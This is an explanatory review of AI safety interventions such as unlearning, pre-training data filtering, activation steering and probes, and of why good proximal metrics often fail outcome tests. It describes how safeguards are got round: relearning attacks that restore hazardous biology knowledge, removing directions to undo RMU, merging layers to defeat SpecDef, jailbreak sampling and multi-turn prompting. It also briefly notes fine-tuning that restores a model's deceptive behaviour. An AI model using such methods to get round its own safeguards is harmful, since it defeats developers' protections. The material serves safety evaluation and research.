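# AI safety interventions that have a convincing mechanism but fail outcome tests

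## What counts as a mechanism and what counts as an outcome

A safety intervention is a deliberate change to an AI language model, its training data, its instructions or its surroundings, meant to reduce harm. Developers can remove harmful material from the training data, train a finished model to decline certain requests, adjust its internal computation while it runs, or give it standing instructions. Each intervention comes with a mechanism, an account of what the intervention changes and why that change should alter the model's behaviour. For instance, if training has erased a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, then no wording of a prompt should elicit that knowledge.

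Some interventions with a persuasive mechanism do badly when tested on the result that matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes a general pattern in which safety metrics can improve while the property they stand for remains uncertain. Understanding how that happens requires some knowledge of what goes on inside a language model and what researchers mean when they report that a method worked.

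### From text to activations to output

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them using the surrounding tokens. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

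A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, for a medical experiment. This model has 28 layers and computes 3,584 activations per token at each layer, so a 100-token question produces about ten million activations before the first word of the answer appears.

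Training sets the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's units. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, while the activations change. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions or polite refusals.

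The public uses AI systems, which include more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Filters that block harmful inputs or outputs are also part of the system, so a change that works on the model alone can be useless or unnecessary in the product.

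Researchers have a few standard tools for reading and altering activations. A list of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space that corresponds to a concept or behaviour. A simple way to find a direction is to average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reduce to two claims: concepts combine by adding their vectors, and the size of a vector gives the intensity of the concept. They report good support for the hypothesis holding for some concepts, and evidence from some models that it does not hold for all.

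A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether a concept is present, and what it detects is a correlation. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output, so its success justifies further experiments but proves little by itself.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once, and rebuilds the activations from those features. Researchers try to interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Some information is lost in the rebuilding. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, and GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing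 power.

### Where an intervention can act

Developers can intervene in four places. They can change the training data, for example by filtering out papers on pathogens before pre-training. They can change the weights through fine-tuning, which is how they do both refusal training and unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. They can steer the model by changing its activations while it runs, usually by adding or removing a direction, without changing the weights. Finally, they can change the text around the request, especially the system prompt, which holds standing instructions and comes before the user's message.

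Where an intervention is applied affects who can undo it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can immediately drop the system prompt and steering, and can use fine-tuning to restore knowledge that was filtered out.

### Three levels of evidence

Suppose a company wants its assistant to stop writing phishing emails. Its engineers record the model's activations on 500 requests for phishing emails and 500 requests for ordinary business emails, then subtract the business average from the phishing average to get a "fraud" direction. When a request's activations lie far along that direction, the system steers the model towards refusal.

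The engineers first check the mechanism. On new phishing requests, the activations lie far along the fraud direction, and the push moves them by the intended amount. This is evidence that the engineers altered what they meant to alter, but it does not yet show what the assistant writes.

The engineers next take a proximal measure, which is one close to the mechanism. On a fixed list of 200 phishing requests, the assistant complied with 120 before the change and now complies with 6. This result looks excellent, and many research papers would report no further tests.

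An outcome test measures whether an intervention reduces harm in the complete system, under the conditions and against the opponents it will face. The company gives 20 people a day each with the finished product and offers a reward for any usable phishing email. Before the change, 19 of them succeeded, and after it, 17 do. Most ask for a friendly reminder from a bank's security team and add the false link themselves. The assistant has also started to refuse some small businesses that want help chasing unpaid invoices.

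The engineers' measurements were all correct. The problem is the two assumptions that connect the levels: that moving the activations changes what the assistant will write for a determined person, and that a fixed list of requests resembles what such a person will ask. A researcher who relies on those assumptions is using the proximal measure as a surrogate for the outcome. The term "surrogate" comes from medicine, where a trial may track blood pressure instead of strokes.

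### Behaviour in use and harm in the world

People often confuse two meanings of "outcome". One is how the complete system behaves when people use it. The other is how much harm occurs, such as how many people lose their savings to phishing. Even if the invented company had stopped all 20 testers, fraudsters could still have moved to another model or written the emails by hand.

Output that a test counts as harmful may also be of no use to a criminal. In *Beyond AUROC*, a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 40 outputs that the widely used HarmBench evaluation had labelled harmful. Only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The test prompts may also be harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 160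 "harmful" prompts of a large jailbreak comparison and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged one of the ten prompts on political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Answering the other nine lowers a model's safety score but probably harms nobody.

Most studies measure behaviour, and usually only a narrow part of it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on isolated single exchanges, 89% use fixed data, and 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, which leave out how serious each failure is. They also point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm that users experience. Yu and colleagues present the percentages as indicative, and they describe benchmarks rather than intervention studies, but people who develop interventions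 take many of their tests from these benchmarks.

Benchmarks can miss even changes in a model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Real-world harm is even harder to measure, because serious cases are rare and the people who cause them hide. Outcome tests in this field therefore nearly always measure the whole system's behaviour under realistic conditions.

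### Three common measurements

Three numbers recur in work on safety interventions, and each is easy to misread.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a benchmark of four-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,157 questions, but the set used in later studies has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can resist training. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry in that smaller set.

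Guessing scores 25%, so the scale effectively starts there. A model that knows the answers to 40 questions in 100 and guesses the other 60 will get about 15 of those right and score about 55%. Li and colleagues' own unlearning method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. If the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, it went from knowing about 54% of the answers to knowing about 6%.

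Li and colleagues chose questions near the dangerous material and left out the most sensitive, which is why the benchmark's name includes "proxy". They held back 122 of the sensitive biology questions and found that models scored about the same on them as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on the secret ones, but weaker evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because both sets are multiple-choice. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

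In jailbreak research, attack success rate usually means the share of target requests on which at least one attack succeeds, rather than the share of all attempts that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this distinction matters. Suppose an attacker tries each of 100 forbidden requests ten times. If 50 of the 1,000 attempts work, spread over 40 different requests, the rate is 5% by attempts and 40% by requests. With enough tries, the rate by requests can approach 100% even for a model that almost always refuses. One published comparison allowed 392 tries per request for one attack method and only one for the other. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

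Outcome tests also need a judge, usually another AI model, to decide what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems each have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, and one looks safer even though they fail equally often.

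AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a measure used to grade classifiers such as probes, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses probes to detect language models' mistakes in calling outside software tools, gives the scale as 0.5 for random performance and 1.0 for perfect separation. Suppose a detector gives three attacks the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and four harmless prompts 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 0.83. But an operator who can accept no false alarms must flag only scores above 0.7, which catches one of the three attacks.

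A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four models and twelve families of jailbreak. The best average AUROC was 0.962. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the detector with that score caught 17.4% of attacks on average, and no internal detector caught more than 41.6%.

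### What it means for an intervention to fail

An intervention can fail in four ways. It may have no effect on the outcome, a smaller effect than its advocates claimed, or an effect that disappears under pressure. Or it may have a lasting effect that is cancelled by harm elsewhere.

The medical experiment by Basu and colleagues includes examples of three of these. They gave models 400 patient messages, 144 of which physicians had marked as hazards that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the hazards and missed 79. Yet a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The information was therefore present in the activations, and the natural next step was to try to make the model use it.

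Steering with a sparse autoencoder had no effect. The researchers turned up the top 20 of the 3,695 features they had found to be associated with hazards, and the model corrected none of its 79 misses. Adding a single direction, computed from the difference between caught and missed hazards, corrected 19 of the 79 at its highest strength and made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. That is a far smaller gain than one might expect from an AUROC of 0.982. In another model, built to compute its answers through named medical concepts, adjusting those concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but undid 25 of 47 correct detections, which would be a net loss for patients.

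Even slight pressure, such as putting a harmful request into the past tense, can get around safety fine-tuning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Asking repeatedly also works. In the large comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, Llama 2 7B Chat was among the safest models, with a single plain attempt succeeding on 31% of requests. When they sampled 50 answers per request at a high randomness setting, without a jailbreak, at least one succeeded on 83% of requests. They used a different judge, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the judge alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

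None of these failures proves that the mechanism didn't exist. In the Qwen experiment, the internal signal was real, and there are several possible explanations for the weak steering. The later layers may not use that signal to produce an answer. The steering direction may also have been wrong, since its cosine similarity with the direction that separates hazards from harmless messages was only 0.50, where 1 would mean identical. The autoencoder's features may also have been poor, because it was trained on activations from just 62,662 tokens.

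Successes need equally careful interpretation. At a low strength, the computed direction corrected 5 of the 79 misses, while a random direction that Basu and colleagues used as a control corrected 7.

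## Unlearning: knowledge that is hidden but not removed

A model pre-trained on thousands of virology papers can answer questions about viruses. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the weights, and a jailbreak may still extract it. Unlearning aims to remove it. The surest way to do so would be to train a new model without the papers, but this usually costs too much, so developers fine-tune the existing model instead.

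*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a formal definition of successful unlearning. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if it has erased that difference, so that nobody could work out the year from the weights. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the fact (here, the founding year), and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Nobody can calculate the mutual information directly for a real language model, so researchers test for leftover knowledge by trying to extract it.

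### Two methods and their losses

Fine-tuning reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. Unlearning needs a forget set of text, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, and a retain set of text that the model should still handle well.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, changes the activations. The developer draws a random vector u, fixes a scale c, and trains the model so that every token of dangerous text produces activations close to c·u at a chosen layer. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning against Relearning Attacks*, write the loss as

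L = average over forget texts of Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where h(t) is the list of activations for token t and the bars measure the distance between two vectors. A further term penalises changes to the activations on the retain set. After training, a question about a pathogen should reach the later layers as noise, while a question about cookery passes through normally.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) works on the output probabilities. It is a refinement of gradient ascent, which pushes down the probability of the forget texts for as long as training lasts and can wreck the model's other abilities. NPO compares the probability that the current model gives a forget text, π(x), with the probability that the original model gave it, π₀(x):

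L = −(2/β) × average over forget texts of log σ(−β log[π(x)/π₀(x)])

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. For each text, NPO's gradient is the one used in gradient ascent multiplied by 2σ(β log[π(x)/π₀(x)]). At the start the two probabilities are equal, so the multiplier is 1. With β set to 1, it falls to about 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as it was initially. The updates therefore weaken as a text becomes less likely, which limits the damage to the rest of the model.

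### Why low scores looked like erasure

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. The RMU version scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original model and 25% for guessing. On MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, it scored only one point lower than the original.

They also used the logit lens, a technique that turns the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In the original model, they could read correct answers from layer 19. In the RMU model, even the best layer gave only 31.8% accuracy. Li and colleagues had already reported that probes found little and that GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that break a model's safeguards, also failed. An engineer could reasonably conclude from these results that the knowledge was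 gone.

Łucki and colleagues trained another copy of Zephyr to refuse questions on the same topics, and it scored 27.9%, lower than the RMU model. Researchers don't expect refusal training to erase knowledge, so the RMU model's score may not mean that its knowledge was erased.

Most of the knowledge then came back without retraining on it. When Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on ten texts from the retain set, which by definition excludes the hazardous material, its score rose to 61.6%. When they instead removed one direction from the activations at each layer, without changing the weights, it scored 64.7%. The NPO model recovered less, scoring 52.7% after fine-tuning on the ten texts and 45.1% with the directions removed, so NPO had either hidden the knowledge better or removed some of it.

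The logit lens and the probes did not detect the knowledge because they read activations. RMU fills the activations with noise when the model detects a hazardous topic, but the facts stay in the weights and become usable again once the noise stops.

### The relearning test

If fine-tuning on ten harmless texts restores a model's knowledge of virology, the knowledge must still have been in the model, because the texts couldn't have taught it. Fine-tuning on the forbidden material is harder to interpret, because a model that then answers correctly may have recovered old knowledge or learned it again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by fine-tuning the model on some facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from them, such as the years in which unrelated events took place.

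They split the facts at random into five parts of 157 and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model does much better than guessing on the fifth part, its weights must still have held the answers. They tried several learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) and kept the one that recovered the most. They also excluded unlearning runs that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by more than 5%, because damaging the model in general can also remove knowledge.

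The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after this fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from pre-training, it was at least 88% for RMU and the two other methods tested. Guessing inflates this figure a little. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores about 57%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model keeps about four-fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing.

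The one exception was a set of invented names and birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught to the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* explains that the first version of this dataset gave some names two different birthdays. After they fixed the error, fine-tuning on some of the birthdays no longer recovered the others, so unlearning seems to have removed them from the weights. Facts from a brief fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than facts from pre-training. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts will overstate how robust unlearning is for real hazards.

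### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, show how much the result of a relearning test depends on the tester's choice of learning rate and number of steps. They attacked ten earlier defences, most of them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at five learning rates, and stopped each attack once the model scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions. The table gives the average number of steps and the average final score for some of the models. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and ELM is another unlearning method.

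| Model | Score before attack | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 steps, 55.8% | 40 steps, 62.5% | 30 steps, 63.4% | 23 steps, 65.1% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 steps, 50.6% | 66 steps, 61.3% | 40 steps, 61.6% | 46 steps, 63.1% |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps, 60.7% | 33 steps, 63.5% | 23 steps, 62.1% | 20 steps, 67.1% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 steps, 30.7% | 126 steps, 60.9% | 66 steps, 63.8% | 66 steps, 61.8% |
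| Filtered pre-training data | 40.8% | not run | not run | 510 steps, 47.6% | 126 steps, 61.8% |
| No safeguard | 48.2% | 93 steps, 60.7% | 30 steps, 65.1% | 20 steps, 62.9% | 10 steps, 60.9% |

A researcher who tested TAR only at the lowest learning rate would report excellent robustness, since 510 steps of attack raised its score by less than two points. At five times that rate, TAR failed after about 126 steps. The attack at the lowest rate may have ended too early. The training algorithm moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 510 steps at 10⁻⁶ can move a weight by a total of about 0.00051. At the three middle rates Rosati and colleagues tried, TAR failed once a weight could have moved by 0.00061 to 0.00066.

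A model's score before the attack is a poor guide to how quickly it recovers. ELM starts lowest, below the level of guessing, and recovers fastest of the four treated models. The untreated model starts at 48.2% and needs 20 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ to pass 60%, so it also learns something from the attack, perhaps new facts or just how to handle the questions. The RMU model needs 30 steps. By this measure, RMU added ten steps to the attack and TAR added 46.

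A short attack can also make unlearning look more robust than it is. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) applies unlearning to a model's deceptive behaviour. After an attacker fine-tuned the best version on ten examples, it was deceptive in only 2% to 3% of new cases, but after 25 examples the rate was 88%.

Rosati and colleagues also built their own defence, SpecDef, and showed how to defeat it. Where a loss curves sharply, training has to take small steps or it overshoots. SpecDef takes a few of the factors by which a layer stretches its input, multiplies them by 10,000 or more, and adds a second layer that cancels the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. But the loss now curves so sharply that any step small enough to avoid overshooting is too small to change anything. At a multiplier of 10,000, every attack at the learning rates in the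 table made the ELM model collapse before it could relearn.

An attacker who knows about SpecDef can merge the two layers again. Rosati and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If an attacker replaces each layer with a chain of k layers, the largest stretching factor falls to its k-th root, so a chain of four layers reduces a factor of 10,000 to 10. The model also grows in proportion to k. They conclude that defences of this kind can make accidental misuse less likely but offer little security against a skilled attacker.

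### Why relearning works so fast

Xiao and colleagues attribute the speed of relearning to the directions in which unlearning moves a model's activations. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on a forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds directions at right angles to one another and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each. A few directions accounted for nearly all the variation. Unlearning had moved the activations mainly along these few, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along the other directions.

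Their formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses in direction k is

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Directions with more variance contribute more to each training update, so every step closes a larger fraction of the remaining gap. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 2% in the second, which would need 100 times as many steps to catch up. The derivation assumes that activations respond in a straight line to small changes in the weights, so the formula is an approximation.

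If this is right, unlearning should last longer when it acts along the low-variance directions. Xiao and colleagues built minor component unlearning (MCU) to do this. It removes the average and the top few directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts only on the rest. Adding MCU to plain RMU hardly helped. It lowered the score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions after relearning from 54.6% to 53.9%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. The best results came from combining MCU with a different unlearning loss and with CIR, an earlier technique that filters common directions out of the training updates. With that loss and CIR alone, scores after relearning were 37.2% on cybersecurity and 29.7% on biology. Adding MCU lowered them to 31.6% and 26.4%. The MMLU score stayed within a point of the original.

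These results are much better than RMU's, but most of the gain comes from CIR. The evidence for MCU itself is weak. The final score used a fifth of the 144 biology questions and a fifth of the 203 cybersecurity questions. That is about 29 biology questions, so the improvement in biology amounts to about one question. The researchers also chose how many directions to remove based on scores after relearning, the same scores they report. With CIR in place, an older technique called sharpness-aware minimization did better than MCU on cybersecurity, at 28.5%.

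The explanation has better support than the method, since the high-variance directions do seem to matter. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead of the top ones, the cybersecurity score after relearning was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) looks at weights, whereas Xiao and colleagues look at activations. Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the training text activates the input to that weight. An edit should therefore survive fine-tuning on harmless text if it falls on weights that matter for the forbidden subject and for little else. The paper scores unlearning methods by how well their edits fit this pattern. On a benchmark of invented facts, this score had a rank correlation of 0.78 with resistance to relearning, compared with 0.36 for the total distance the weights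 had moved. The argument is weaker when the attacker has some of the forbidden text, because fine-tuning on it activates those inputs again.

Chen and colleagues also built a method on this principle, which deletes the weights that matter most for the forbidden subject. On Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered the cybersecurity score from 58% to 43%, and fine-tuning on harmless text did not raise it again. The same fine-tuning raised RMU's score from 48% back up to 55%. But 43% is still far above guessing, so the model kept a good deal of its cybersecurity knowledge. The deletions also made the model worse overall, cutting its MMLU score from 79% to 67%.

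*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) proposes another defence. Fine-tuning on 60 samples brought a Zephyr model treated with NPO back to 63% on the WMDP biology questions, but with the new defence added, the model scored 36%. However, fine-tuning on 60 samples is a light attack, and TAR also looked strong under one.

### Suppressing a single feature

Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge by suppressing the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, tested this with biology features in two small Gemma models. Setting a feature to zero had no useful effect, and the models' biology scores fell only when it was set to negative values. Suppressing one feature could lower the score with few side effects, but suppressing several at once to cover more topics caused side effects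 at least as large as those of RMU.

A later paper, *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, reports suppressing one French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3. The model stopped writing French, but it still understood French, and its MMLU score held up. If the model had been tested only on writing French, the unlearning would have looked like a complete success.

A model that no longer writes dangerous laboratory protocols but still understands them might spot the mistake in an attacker's protocol. Languages may be a special case, since a model probably shares much of its understanding across them, and a French-specific feature would then hold only a small part of what it knows. Even so, anyone who claims to have removed a capability by suppressing a feature should test comprehension as well as output.

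### Filtering the pre-training data

Developers who choose their pre-training data can keep a model from acquiring the knowledge at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering. They used a language model to compile a blocklist of terms from 24,453 biology papers. Their strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

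They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted far longer than any model with a safeguard added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. It soon stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. This is what we would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

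O'Brien and colleagues ran the 10,000-step attack at only one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the result may not hold at other rates. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, a filtered model from the same project withstood 510 steps at 10⁻⁵, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ its score passed 60% after about 126 steps. The two results are hard to compare, partly because the teams scored their models differently. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They therefore used a subset of 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone, and a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered model's starting score of 40.8% in the table may therefore reflect very little knowledge, but the longest-answer trick can't explain a score of 61.8%.

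Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. An attacker could therefore get help from a filtered model by giving it the right papers or letting it search the web. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

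The researchers also mixed papers rewritten with wrong biology into the later part of training, to try to protect the filtered models better than filtering alone. This often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess well on the test.

### When users cannot change the weights

Most of the attacks described so far require a copy of the weights. If a company keeps its weights private and sells access through a website or API, users can only send text. Such a company doesn't need removal in Deeb and Roger's sense, because knowledge that users can't extract through conversation does no harm, even if it is still in the weights. This is the most favorable setting for unlearning, and researchers have tested it directly.

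*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) extends WMDP into a benchmark called WMDP++, which reports the highest score achieved under any of several prompt attacks. The attacks include worked examples placed before the question, persuasive conversations and automated searches for strings. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and NPO have similar biology scores before the attacks, at 25% and 29%. Under the strongest attack, the score rises only to 28% with RMU but to 54% with NPO. The untreated model scores 69%.

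So RMU, which ten harmless texts can undo, holds up well against people who can only write prompts. But it also lowers scores on the other half of WMDP++, a set of safe questions on neighbouring subjects. Llama-3-8B answered all the safe biology questions correctly before unlearning and 26% after RMU, about the level of guessing. Its MMLU score fell from 60% to 40%. Zephyr-7B's score on the safe biology questions fell from 98% to 47%, which a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed, because its MMLU score fell by just one point.

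There are only 100 of these safe questions per domain, a language model wrote them, and no expert checked the biology ones. But a fall from 100% to 26% is far too large for a few bad questions to explain, and a biology student using the model would notice it.

Ordinary conversation can also bring back knowledge. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned models the WMDP biology questions, then asked them to reconsider without saying whether the answer was right. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 47.8% for a Llama model treated with NPO, but stayed at about 27% for one treated with RMU. When told that an answer was wrong, the NPO model changed it 99% of the time and the RMU model only 18% of the time. Pan and Wang suspect that RMU makes a model's answers on the subject rigid rather than removing its knowledge. When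 they then removed the wrong answer from the options, the RMU model chose correctly 37% of the time, against 33% for guessing, so conversation recovered very little of whatever knowledge it retains.

Results from the second half of 2026 show the same split between methods. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), a single priming exchange, in which the user brings the forgotten material back into the conversation, completely reversed the unlearning done by a simplified version of NPO. The paper's new method leaked far less. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that withstood rephrased questions, jailbreak templates and automated searches, but did worse once the attacker could fine-tune the model on the forgotten data. Both papers used invented facts about fictional authors, and the first tested only 40 questions. Invented facts may be easier to unlearn than real ones, so simplified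 NPO's failure is stronger evidence than the other methods' successes.

A company that keeps its weights private can use a method like RMU to stop most prompts from retrieving knowledge, if it accepts worse answers on related subjects and doesn't let users fine-tune the model. Many companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and fine-tuning on ten harmless texts was enough to bring the RMU version of Zephyr back to 61.6%. The company's own updates could also accidentally restore the knowledge, so it would have to apply the unlearning method last and test the model again after every round of training.

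## Steering a model's internal activations

Unlike unlearning and data filtering, steering doesn't change a model's weights, so a developer can adjust the strength of the steering or switch it off without retraining the model. The mechanism sounds plausible because, if some direction in the activations corresponds to honesty, moving the activations along it should make the model more honest.

### How to make a steering vector

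Suppose a developer wants a model to flatter its users less. The usual recipe is contrastive activation addition, the method that Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited for side effects. The developer writes a set of questions with two answer options, one flattering and one frank. The model reads each question p twice, once followed by the flattering answer y₊ and once by the frank answer y₋. Each time, the developer records the activations h at one layer, at the token that gives the letter of the answer. The steering vector is the average difference over all N questions:

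v = (1/N) × Σ [h(p, y₊) − h(p, y₋)]

The two versions of a question differ only in the answer, so the effects of its topic, length and wording mostly cancel out. When the model later answers a user, the developer adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + m·v

Here m is the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from flattery. Suppose a toy model has three activations per token, which average (4, 1, 2) for flattering answers and (1, 1, 3) for frank ones. The vector is the difference, (3, 0, −1). At a strength of −0.5, a token with activations (5, 2, 2) becomes (3.5, 2, 2.5), and the later layers take these new values as input.

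The theory doesn't specify which layer to steer, which tokens to steer or how strongly, so developers try many combinations and keep whichever does best on a set of test prompts. Steering too weakly has no effect, and steering too strongly makes the model write nonsense.

### Turning up a single feature

A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without any paired examples. It rebuilds the activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a number that gives how active the feature is. To clamp feature i, the developer replaces its activity fᵢ with a fixed value c and leaves the other features as they were. If the developer also adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, the new activations are

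h′ = h + (c − fᵢ)·dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Clamping is therefore a kind of steering whose strength depends on the text. With c set to 12, a feature that is inactive gets a push of 12, and one that already stands at 12 gets none.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) then tested whether the same technique could reduce social bias, using 29 features related to bias and politics. The model's scores on general exams changed little at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but fell steeply beyond that range.

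Even within the safe range, a feature's label was a poor guide to its effect. One feature responded to discussions of gender bias, and turning it up from −5 to 5 raised the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration itself raised it by only 3.9%. Anthropic explains that a label describes the texts in which a feature is active, which doesn't guarantee that turning the feature up has a matching effect on the output. Two features worked as hoped. The better one, for "multiple perspectives and balance", lowered bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test without reducing accuracy. But in a small trial, changing the prompt was about as precise as steering.

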